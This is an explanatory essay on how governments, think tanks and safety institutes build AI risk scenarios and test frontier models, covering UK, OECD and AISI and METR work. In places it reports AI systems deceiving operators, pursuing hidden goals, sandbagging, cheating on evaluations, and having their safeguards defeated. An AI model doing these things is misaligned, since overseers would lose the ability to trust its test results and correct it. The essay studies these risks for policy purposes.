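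These thinkers reasoned in a way that would be out of place in a planning department. Sarma and colleagues describe a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom examine the claim that engineers can probably build intelligence because evolution produced it. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on one planet in ten or almost never, so their own existence is weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence without this flaw, such as the separate evolution of clever behaviour in octopuses and crows.

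Forecasting tournaments were another source. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political experts' predictions and found that many were little better than chance. In a tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011, his team won by finding the most accurate forecasters, training them and combining their answers. AI forecasters now use similar methods. Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record, drops the most extreme estimates and takes the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose five members give AGI by some date a chance of 2, 10, 20, 40 and 90 per cent. Dropping the highest and lowest leaves odds of 1/9, 1/4 and 2/3. The cube root of their product is about 0.26, or a probability of 21 per cent. A simple average of all five would have given 32 per cent, largely because of the 90 per cent estimate.

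Safety engineering has the best claim to be the source of AI risk modelling. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to adapt techniques from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One is the fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from a hazard. For an AI model that can write malicious software, an analyst might make these estimates for one year:

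- a criminal gets past the model's safeguards: 50 per cent
- if so, the criminal attacks a hospital: 10 per cent
- if so, the attack succeeds: 20 per cent

The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. If a successful attack would cost £40 million, the expected loss is £400,000 a year, and safeguards that halved the first probability would save £200,000. The last probability, 0.2, must be the success rate of criminals who have already got past the safeguards, since they are probably more skilled than most. An analyst who used the average criminal's success rate would underestimate the danger, which is why Touzet and colleagues insist on modelling how the steps depend on each other.

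They call each such path a scenario, but they reject Wack's view of scenarios, writing that scenarios without estimates "cannot support real decision-making trade-offs". Their definition of risk comes from a 1981 article by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on nuclear safety and asked what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

### Which sources mattered more?

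These other fields arguably did more than corporate foresight to shape how analysts study AI's dangers. Philosophers supplied the central fear, computer security specialists supplied red-teaming, and engineers supplied methods for tracing how a hazard leads to harm. Most of this work is also meant to produce a number, or at least a ranking, whereas planners in Shell's tradition learned to work without probabilities. If Shell had never hired Wack, researchers would probably still test AI models for dangerous abilities in much the same way.

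Defenders of foresight can reply that these methods, such as event trees, can follow an attack on a hospital but are much less help in imagining how the United States and China would behave if one of them were about to build AGI. For questions like that, governments have turned to scenario sets, which in Britain came from a foresight office. Informal influence also leaves few records. The 2014 review of scenario planning shows that at least one person paid to think about AI risk had read Schwartz, and others may have read him without writing about it.

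Some of the competing methods also share origins with corporate foresight. Touzet and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo simulation, in which Kahn was an expert before he turned to scenarios, and red-teaming drew heavily on Cold War war games, some of which RAND ran. These shared origins are not evidence that companies influenced the methods. The documents show that corporate foresight helped governments write AI scenarios, but not that it shaped the tests and risk models that other analysts use.

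Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues could plausibly have arrived at the method of *AI 2027* (2025) independently. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story of AI systems speeding up their own development, one event at a time from the present, as Kahn's stories about war did. Sarma and colleagues report that defenders of this approach think it forces critics to say which step they find implausible. Kahn also valued detail because it made vague disagreements concrete. But anyone who describes future events in order might discover that advantage, so without a record of borrowing, the similarity is weak evidence that the method came from Kahn.

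The grades below apply to influence from corporate foresight and the wider tradition around it. "Separate origin" means a practice has a well-known source outside that tradition, and "unproven" means nobody has shown where the practice came from.

| Practice | Origin | Route into AI risk analysis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government scenarios for AI | Shell's and Schwartz's methods, plus Zwicky's morphological analysis | The Government Office for Science applied its own toolkit | Documented adoption, partly from companies |
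| CIGI's national security scenarios | Government foresight at the OECD | Cass-Beggs changed jobs | Documented adoption, through a person |
| Futures Wheel for AI products | Glenn's work in 1971 | Govers and colleagues chose it from foresight collections | Documented adoption, not from companies |
| Cambridge's expert horizon scans | RAND's Delphi method, through conservation science | Sutherland worked with the centre, but on biology | Common ancestry |
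| RAND's scenarios for AGI | American defence planning | The same institution, with no citation of Kahn | Common ancestry |
| Red-teaming of AI models | War games and computer security | The 2018 report on malicious use recommended it | Separate origin, with some common ancestry |
| Risk models that trace a hazard to a harm | Nuclear and other safety engineering | Touzet and colleagues adapted it | Separate origin |
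| Probability forecasts of AGI | Tetlock's research and forecasting tournaments | Forecasting groups took up AI questions | Separate origin |
| Step-by-step stories such as *AI 2027* | Unclear, though Kahn wrote similar ones | No record of borrowing | Unproven, possibly independent invention |
| OpenAI's futurist and Strategic Futures posts | Unclear | Only the job titles suggest a link | Unproven |

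## How are official AI scenarios built, and what are they good for?

British officials wrote their first AI scenarios in a hurry to have them ready for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. They published the full report, including its method, in April 2025, and a second set of scenarios in June 2026. Both sets show how much the scenarios depend on a procedure and how much on the judgement of the people who run it.

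### How 32 futures became five

For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials used reading and workshops to identify 27 important but hard-to-predict factors in the future of AI, such as whether anyone could explain a model's behaviour and how much global conflict there would be. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far governments cooperate.

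The Office also listed some developments it considered fairly certain, such as the leading models continuing to improve and a few companies staying at or near the front. This resembles Wack's search for predetermined elements, but the Office relied mostly on trends that experts expected to continue.

The officials then gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes. For instance, big technology companies could control access, or access could be open, with many start-ups and models that anyone can download. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 (2⁵) possible futures.

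To shorten the list, the officials compared every outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties, which takes 40 comparisons. Suppose they decided that people would not use AI for nearly everything if it had hardly improved. That judgement fixes two of the five uncertainties and leaves three free, so it removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 futures, leaving 24. Suppose they also decided that people would not use AI for nearly everything if it were unsafe. Eight futures combine those two outcomes, but the first judgement already removed the four in which AI has hardly improved, so the list falls to 20. Four such judgements, each sharing one outcome with the one before, would leave 13 futures, the number on the Office's shortlist.

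Experts then voted on the 13, and the Office kept five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". That test makes sense for a workshop, where scenarios need to hold people's interest, but it has little to do with how likely or damaging a scenario would be. Finally, the officials wrote a full story for each scenario and replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5.

Both scenarios with open access scored 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with controlled access scored 4 or 5. This pattern, which is easy to miss in the stories, came from how the Office chose and scored the scenarios. Anyone who relied on the scores to think about open models would have mistaken those choices for evidence that openness is dangerous and control is safe. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, for example, a closely controlled system may have become able to bypass its safety measures, yet the scenario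 scored 4 for safety.

### The 2026 update

For the second set, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the government's technology department. It moved job losses out of the uncertainty about use, which made six uncertainties, and defined a scale from 1 to 5 for each. That allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Ruling out one pair of values now removes 5⁴ = 625 of them, which is only 4 per cent of the total instead of a quarter, and checking every pair would take 375 comparisons. Experts could not sensibly vote on the thousands of futures that would survive, so judgement had to do most of the selecting. Four of the new scenarios are revisions of old ones:

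| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access becomes easier, and use falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Use rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Its theme of unsafe AI moves to Take-Off |
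| None | Augmented Growth | A new scenario in which AI is capable and mostly safe |

The Office dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. Even if models no longer improved quickly, companies could find new uses for the ones they had. The scores are rough. In its list of changes, the Office says it raised Slow Burn's access score from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself has a 3. A capability score of 1 also means something different in each set, because the Office defined the 2026 scale relative to the better AI of 2026.

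The most important change is to safety in the fastest scenario. The 2023 version said only that a system might get round its safeguards. In Take-Off, the leading system picked up hidden goals during training. It controls critical systems and deceives its operators, who are too worried about losing a race with China to take the warnings seriously. The new score fits this scenario, in which the American government and a few companies jointly control access to the system but cannot control the system itself.

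Loss of control is also the danger Turing and Good wrote about, so a score that made it look unlikely was a serious flaw. The AI Security Institute may have pressed for the change, but the Office says only that it wanted the score to reflect the scenario's themes and to account for the other scenario it had merged into this one.

The 2026 set still has no scenario in which open AI is safe. Open Frontier, the only one in which powerful AI is available to almost everyone, scores 2 for security.

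### What the Office chose to leave out

Neither set includes new British government policy, so that departments can test their own ideas against the same background. This is reasonable, but the Office itself called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030, so the scenarios are not a guide to where Britain is heading.

The rule is also hard to follow. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the "Five Eyes" countries agree on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so its government must have negotiated and signed an agreement. An official who wanted to test a proposal for international standards would find that the scenario already includes such standards.

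In 2023 the Office also left out any mostly good scenario, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action. It then showed the five scenarios to 32 members of the public. They found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, and they preferred AI Disappoints because, as one of them put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The Office acknowledged that its gloomy scenarios had probably influenced these answers. Phadnis and colleagues found a similar effect among transport experts, whose opinions of a project varied with the scenario they had studied. The optimistic scenario added in 2026, Augmented Growth, is useful partly because officials need a picture of success to work backwards from, as the Office recommends.

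The delay in publishing the first set is harder to defend. A short version came out in October 2023, but the full report, dated January 2024, appeared fifteen months later. It described GPT-4 as a leading model. By the time it was published, OpenAI had released models that reason step by step, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched much of their performance at a fraction of the cost. The Office had warned that parts of the report might soon be out of date. Prompt publication would have let outsiders criticise the method while the scenarios were still current.

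The Office gave no probabilities in either set, so Millett's objection applies here too: nobody has to defend favouring one scenario over another.

### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD partly solved this problem. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described four futures that differ mainly in how fast AI improves. They also gave no probabilities, but they asked nine specialists, including Stuart Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, what they expected by 2030. Most answers fell in the two middle scenarios, though the specialists had little confidence in their answers and considered a wide range of futures plausible. Nine people are a small sample, but a minister learns more from the scenarios with these answers than from the scenarios alone.

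The scenarios are unusually concrete about software. Hobbs and colleagues started from METR's estimate that AI could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 137 minutes, and that this length was doubling every seven months. (Their text also gives the figure as 217 minutes, probably because somebody misread 2 hours 17 minutes.) They then varied the pace:

| Scenario | Assumption | Software task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
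|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then no more | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10 per cent faster | More than a month | Cost of reading DNA, 2000 to 2020 |

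These days have 24 hours, so 24 of them are more than three months of full-time work.

The last row depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 7 months, the next takes 6.3 and the one after that 5.67. The doublings together never take more than 70 months, so the formula would make task lengths infinite in less than six years. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by stopping at month-long tasks, and they admit that 10 per cent is "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30 per cent and in 2034 with 3 per cent.

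They concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four. That is honest, but it gives a government little help in choosing what to prepare for first, because the scenarios range from roughly today's AI to AI that surpasses people at almost everything. They also include much less than the British scenarios about who would control AI or whether countries would fight over it.

The OECD's scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, according to the OECD web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which also describes the scenarios. Hobbs drafted the scenario paper in the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, so this is a documented route from government foresight into one of the main publications on AI risk. The scenarios also drew on AI risk analysts' work, since the figures for task length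 came from METR's tests.

### Slow futures that AI had already overtaken

Nobody can refute a scenario for 2030 before 2030 unless AI is already better than the level described in the scenario, which could then come true only if AI got worse. AI has already surpassed at least part of the slowest scenario in each of the three official sets.

In 2023, the low end of the Office's capability scale was systems that answer one request at a time under human supervision. By the time of its second set of scenarios, AI agents were carrying out long tasks alone. The OECD's "stalls" scenario has AI completing four-hour software tasks in 2030, but METR's figure had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published the paper. Hobbs and colleagues had used information up to October 2025, so their slowest scenario was out of date for software within about four months.

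In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that general-purpose AI systems "struggle to produce original insights", though it saw early signs of progress. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, using almost the same formula. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant, and the proofs establish that no comparably quick method, built from additions and multiplications, exists for the permanent. Lance Fortnow (2026), a specialist in the field, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about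 prime numbers, also came out of work with AI that month.

Specialists had failed to find these proofs for decades, so finding them took original insight by any ordinary standard. The Office's remark was out of date for mathematics within six months.

The Office did separate problems whose answers a computer can check from work such as choosing a hypothesis or designing an experiment, and that distinction still holds up. Mathematics belongs to the first group, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions that a proof-checking program could verify. These proofs are weaker evidence about AI's originality in fields such as history or medicine, where a new idea may take years to test.

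Even so, the proofs affect two of the five scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 is still poor at novel insights. Only the Office's faster scenarios include mathematics among their examples of fields where AI outperforms experts. A department can still use the two slow scenarios to ask what would happen if progress stopped, but it should first raise their starting point to what AI can already do.

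The middle scenarios have a related problem. In one place the Office says that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 39 minutes in February 2026. But the Office's figure for that month is 12 hours, which implies a doubling about every three months.

The difference matters because the Office describes its middle path as a continuation of current trends. On that path, AI in 2030 can do work that would take a person a month, or about 160 hours. That is fewer than four doublings from 12 hours, so software tasks would reach that length in spring 2028 at the slower rate and in early 2027 at the faster one. For software, then, the "continuation" looks more like a sharp slowdown. The Office could fairly reply that METR's measure counts a task as within reach if AI succeeds half the time, and that most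 jobs are messier than programming. Those are good reasons to expect slower progress elsewhere, but the scenario depends on them.

### A think tank's 512 futures

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues wrote the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The scenarios range from a plateau to a take-off, and the other three feature dominant companies, diplomacy after a major accident, and an arms race. Like the British officials, the team used morphological analysis and gave no probabilities. They started with 25 factors and kept nine that would matter to big decisions and were not simply causes or effects of each other. Each factor was either true or false, which made 512 combinations.

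Their definitions are much more precise than the Office's. The Centre for Future Generations counts "powerful open-weight models" as true if the public can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" must include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the European Union and China. In 2028, a reader could check most of the nine, but nobody could check in the same way whether the world had scored 3 or 4 for security.

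Precise definitions also let readers check which futures a judgement removed. The team defined a "clear front-runner" as one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and a "narrow" American lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. It then ruled out futures that had both but no multilateral agreement, which eliminated 64 of the 512. The two conditions contradict each other only if the front-runner is American. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, both would hold, because the best American developer would be behind and therefore less than a year ahead. Taken literally, the rule removed every future in which a Chinese developer is the clear front-runner and there is no multilateral agreement.

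The team removed other futures because it thought them less useful. It left out one in which nobody misuses powerful open models on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers. The Office's sets have the same gap. Legislators deciding whether to restrict open models could consult both groups' scenarios and find that openness usually goes badly, without realising that the writers had selected for that outcome. They would need at least one scenario in which open models are safe, if only to see what they would lose by banning them.

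Outside criticism improved the work. The team first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict. Some of its 20 outside experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also plausible, so the final version has both endings.

The Centre also provides new evidence of corporate influence. It names Shell's 2025 energy scenarios as a model for starting with a catalogue of driving forces and for showing how shortages can slow a technology down. This influence was only partial. The Centre followed Norwegian security planners in using morphological analysis, which it had chosen before the British government published its full report.

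The three projects share contributors, so they are not independent opinions. Hobbs wrote the OECD's scenarios with Docherty, both of them contributed to the Centre's, and Hobbs also advised on or reviewed the British government's 2026 set. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, contributed to both the British and the Centre's work. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but if these experts share a blind spot, all three sets may have it.

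### Playing a future instead of writing it

In a role-play exercise, the participants decide what governments and companies do, whereas in a written scenario the writer makes all of those decisions. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams act as governments and AI companies. They choose which technologies to develop and whether to compete, cooperate or deceive each other, and a facilitator works out the consequences. Its creators include Ross Gruetzemacher and Shahar Avin, who helped lead the 2017 workshop on malicious uses of AI.

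*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. In these games, races to build AI tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

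These findings are plausible, but they come from the facilitators' experience, and the game's designers were already worried about AI races. If the rules reward teams for getting ahead, all 43 groups may well race, and the later games add little evidence beyond the first few. A better test would change one rule, such as how easily teams can verify an agreement, and compare the results across many games.

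Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict how people behave in a conflict. Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave people disguised descriptions of six real disputes and asked how they would end. Those who only thought about the question were right 28 per cent of the time, and specialists in game theory 37 per cent. When participants acted out the dispute, the result matched the real outcome 64 per cent of the time. However, the disputes were between people with fairly ordinary aims, and participants chose from a list of possible outcomes. Nobody yet knows whether role-play would have the same advantage in a game about AI more capable than its players.

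Role-play would be a good way to test written scenarios. Take-Off depends on officials dismissing signs that their AI is deceiving them. The government could give real officials the same ambiguous warnings in an exercise and see how many dismiss them. If hardly any did, the scenario would need a better explanation of how people lost control of the AI.

### Have the scenarios changed any decisions?

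The Office says that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies and that the set is "in regular demand". Demand does not show that the scenarios improved policy, and neither did the downloads that Mark Walport once reported to MPs. No department seems to have published a decision that it changed because of either set. Some changes may be hidden in confidential advice to ministers, and the second set is only six months old, but the first has been available in some form for three years.

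The fullest public example comes from the health department, whose case study appears in the Government Office for Science's 2026 report. Officials assumed highly capable AI and chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They interviewed doctors, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about what each future would mean for patients, staff and the care system. They wanted to find weaknesses in current strategy and actions that would work in all three futures. The case study describes this process in detail but names no action that the department took as a result.

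Dropping both slow scenarios was partly sensible, given how quickly AI has overtaken slow futures. But it also removed the test of a plan that relies too much on AI. Suppose a department wants to give its telephone enquiries to an American company's AI under a five-year contract and dismiss most of its staff. The five scenarios raise different problems:

| Scenario | What could happen to the contract |
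|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The AI still needs human help, but the trained staff have gone |
| Open Frontier | Free models can do the same job, and the department is overpaying |
| Augmented Growth | The plan works, though callers struggle whenever the system fails |
| Transformation Economy | Newly unemployed people flood the lines, and Britain depends on American suppliers |
| Take-Off | Washington restricts access to better systems, and nobody can be sure the AI is obeying its operators |

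A right to leave after two years would help in at least three of these futures, and keeping a small trained team would help in four. An experienced official might have thought of both without scenarios. But the table takes an afternoon to produce and makes it harder for a minister who likes the plan to consider only Augmented Growth. If the department recorded its plan before and after the exercise, somebody could check in 2030 whether the scenarios had changed the contract and whether the change had saved money.

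## How do safety institutes and AI companies watch for danger?

Scenarios help officials prepare for AI that does not exist yet. Safety institutes and AI companies test existing models to find out how dangerous they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. Companies run similar tests on their own models before releasing them.

### From a possible harm to a decision

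Suppose analysts worry that criminals will use an AI model to shut down a water company's billing system and demand money to restore it. They first describe how the attack would unfold, then choose a measurable ability that the attack requires, such as taking over a company's network without human help. They test the model on a simulated network and count how often it succeeds. Then they compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will take stronger precautions. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer might delay its release, and the government might warn water companies.

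Each step has a rough counterpart in corporate foresight, shown here with Shell's work on oil:

| Step | AI monitoring | Corporate foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the harm | Criminals use a model to shut down a billing system | Oil producers hold back supplies and the price soars |
| Choose what to watch | Whether a model can take over a network unaided | Producers' reserves, revenues and public statements |
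| Measure it | Run the model on a simulated network | Read reports and question experts |
| Compare | Check the result against a threshold set in advance | Planners judge whether the news matters |
| Act | Delay the release, add safeguards or warn likely victims | Managers revise their plans, if the news persuades them |

The biggest difference is in how people measure the danger. The life insurers' volunteers read articles about social changes that somebody else had already noticed, while AISI can watch a model attack a network, sometimes before the model is released to the public. But these tests cannot show how much damage a model will do, because that also depends on how well its targets are defended and whether anyone acts on the warning.

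A threshold works much like a signpost because somebody chooses it in advance. For example, Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research. By contrast, committees like the one at SRI had to decide whether a signal mattered after seeing it, when bad news is easier to explain away.

Like Aguilar's formal search, this approach finds only the kinds of harm people designed it to find. A team that tests models for hacking and biology skills still needs people who read widely without looking for anything in particular.

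### Two years of tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025, brought together results from its first two years. They include:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
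| Eleven tasks a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Time an expert needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The last row is encouraging, but AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

One of its studies measured how much a model helps people, which is closer to real danger than an exam score. People without scientific training tried to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. Their success rate was less than 4.7 times as high, because odds are not the same as probability. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times their odds of 1 to 4 would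 give the other group a success rate of about 54 per cent.

Tests can understate what a model can do. AISI raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by giving it better instructions and tools. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, though a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search would have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasons.

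Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it reaches the answer in a way the designers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The trends report does not name the models or their developers. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but a hospital choosing between two models cannot use the results to find the one with better safeguards.

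### Scanning for tools instead of articles

AISI also does work much closer to old-fashioned scanning. An AI agent needs software to connect it to outside services such as a calendar, a web browser or a bank account. Developers publish many of these connectors, known as MCP servers, in public directories. For the trends report, AISI started from 27,899 listings and sorted more than 1,000 finance-related servers into five levels by how much they let an AI do on its own. An AI model classified the servers and people checked its work. Between December 2024 and July 2025, servers at the top two levels, which let an AI carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data, came to dominate new releases.

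Ansoff would probably have recognised this as a weak signal. The servers may not have caused any harm, but they suggested that people were starting to trust AI with money. AISI's count is more systematic than a volunteer's clippings because researchers can repeat it monthly and compare the results. But AISI relied on publishers' descriptions of their servers, and a listing does not show that anyone uses the server.

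AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a larger survey done with the Bank of England, added data on downloads and covered 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that let an AI take action, such as running code or controlling a computer, rose from 24 to 65 per cent of monthly downloads. The paper behind the survey (Stein, 2026) proposes that regulators use the same method to monitor what agents do, in addition to studying what models write.

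In the survey, the number of servers that could make payments grew about 26-fold, from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. The number of tools of every sort grew about 35-fold over roughly the same period, so developers may not have become keener on payments in particular. The increase could still matter to banks, which have to deal with the number of agents moving money, whatever their share of all agents. The survey would miss any tools that banks build privately for their own use.

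### From a small network to a hardened one

AISI's cyber tests show how quickly warning signs can appear. In the December 2025 trends report, it said that models still struggled with realistic, multi-stage attacks. Four months later, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success, in a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network that AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

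The simulated company had weak security and nobody defending it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

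Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would have about a 7 per cent chance of the same result. The test conditions matter more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Repeating the test would not remove any of these advantages. The December result answers the objection that AI could break into only badly secured networks, but AISI has yet to show how the model performs when people are actively defending the network.

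The tests have had trouble keeping up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. From that starting point, after a year of doubling every eight months, the best model would manage 45-minute tasks, compared with about 94 minutes if the length doubled every 4.7 months.

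By May, AISI could no longer measure the best models properly with these tasks. Only six of the tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI built Zero Energy to solve this problem for the larger simulations, but two models beat it the first time AISI tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task that models could complete would have more than doubled while AISI was building the network.

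### METR's measure of task length

METR's measure covers a wider range of software work than AISI's cyber tasks and has become one of the most widely quoted signs of AI progress. METR pays people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. According to emptysqua.re, a software engineering blog, METR sets each task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, since √(1 × 4) = 2. METR then gives the tasks to AI models and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

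METR reported that the length of the tasks AI models can complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These lengths are the time a person would need, and the model may finish much faster. The model would fail about half the time on tasks this long, so the 12-hour figure doesn't mean that a company can leave it alone with a day's work.

The exact number is also very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's range for the 12-hour model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The main conclusion holds at either end of that range. Going from 4 minutes to 5 hours in 23 months would take a doubling every 3.7 months, and going to 66 hours would take one every 2.3 months. Both are much shorter than the seven months that METR originally reported. METR's more recent estimate, which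 uses many models instead of two points, is about 129 days, or a little over four months, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Metavert also reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. If a model appeared to succeed in 50 runs out of 100, at most 42 of those successes would be real. Correcting for this could noticeably shorten the estimated length of the tasks the model can complete half the time.

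Like AISI, METR is running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and it has since added longer ones. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the capacity to measure every new release. In October 2026, several newer models, including GPT-5.5, still had no time-horizon estimate.

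This complicates Sarma and colleagues' suggestion to use the measure as a signpost for AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks. METR would need many tasks of that length to detect the change reliably, and having several skilled people spend weeks on each one would be slow and expensive. Models might reach that level before METR had finished.

### From an ability to a risk

Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk and that a test score should therefore be an input to a risk model. A high score on a hacking test, for example, is not enough to predict how many water companies will lose their billing systems. A complete model would also estimate how criminals behave, whom they attack and how much damage they do.

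Take the water company again. Analysts might make these estimates for one year, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals choose this company | 10% | 10% |
| They get into its network | 30% | 30% |
| They reach the billing system before anyone notices | 20% | 50% |
| The company's backups fail | 40% | 40% |
| **All four happen** | **0.24%** | **0.6%** |

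If a successful attack costs £20 million, the expected loss rises from £48,000 to £120,000 a year. The increase is £72,000 a year for one company, or £72 million for a thousand similar ones.

A test like Zero Energy mainly helps with the third step, and someone still has to judge how success on a simulated network translates to a real network with staff on duty. Analysts can put that question to experts using the Delphi method. If the experts finished with a median of 50 per cent and a range from 30 to 80, the chance of a successful attack would be between 0.36 and 0.96 per cent. SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, ran a Delphi study in 2025 to estimate how AI affects cyberattacks, so RAND's method is now part of AI risk modelling.

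The experts could agree about the third step and still get the final probability wrong. If AI makes attacks so cheap that criminals target twice as many companies, the first probability rises to 20 per cent and the final one to 1.2 per cent. Testing a model on a simulated network would not reveal this increase, because it depends on what criminals decide to do.

These numbers are guesses multiplied together, but the table shows which guess matters and what could be done about it. Halving the chance that backups fail would cut the risk with AI from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent, close to the risk without AI, and the company could do that without waiting for OpenAI or the government. Touzet and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how laboratory results relate to real-world risk.

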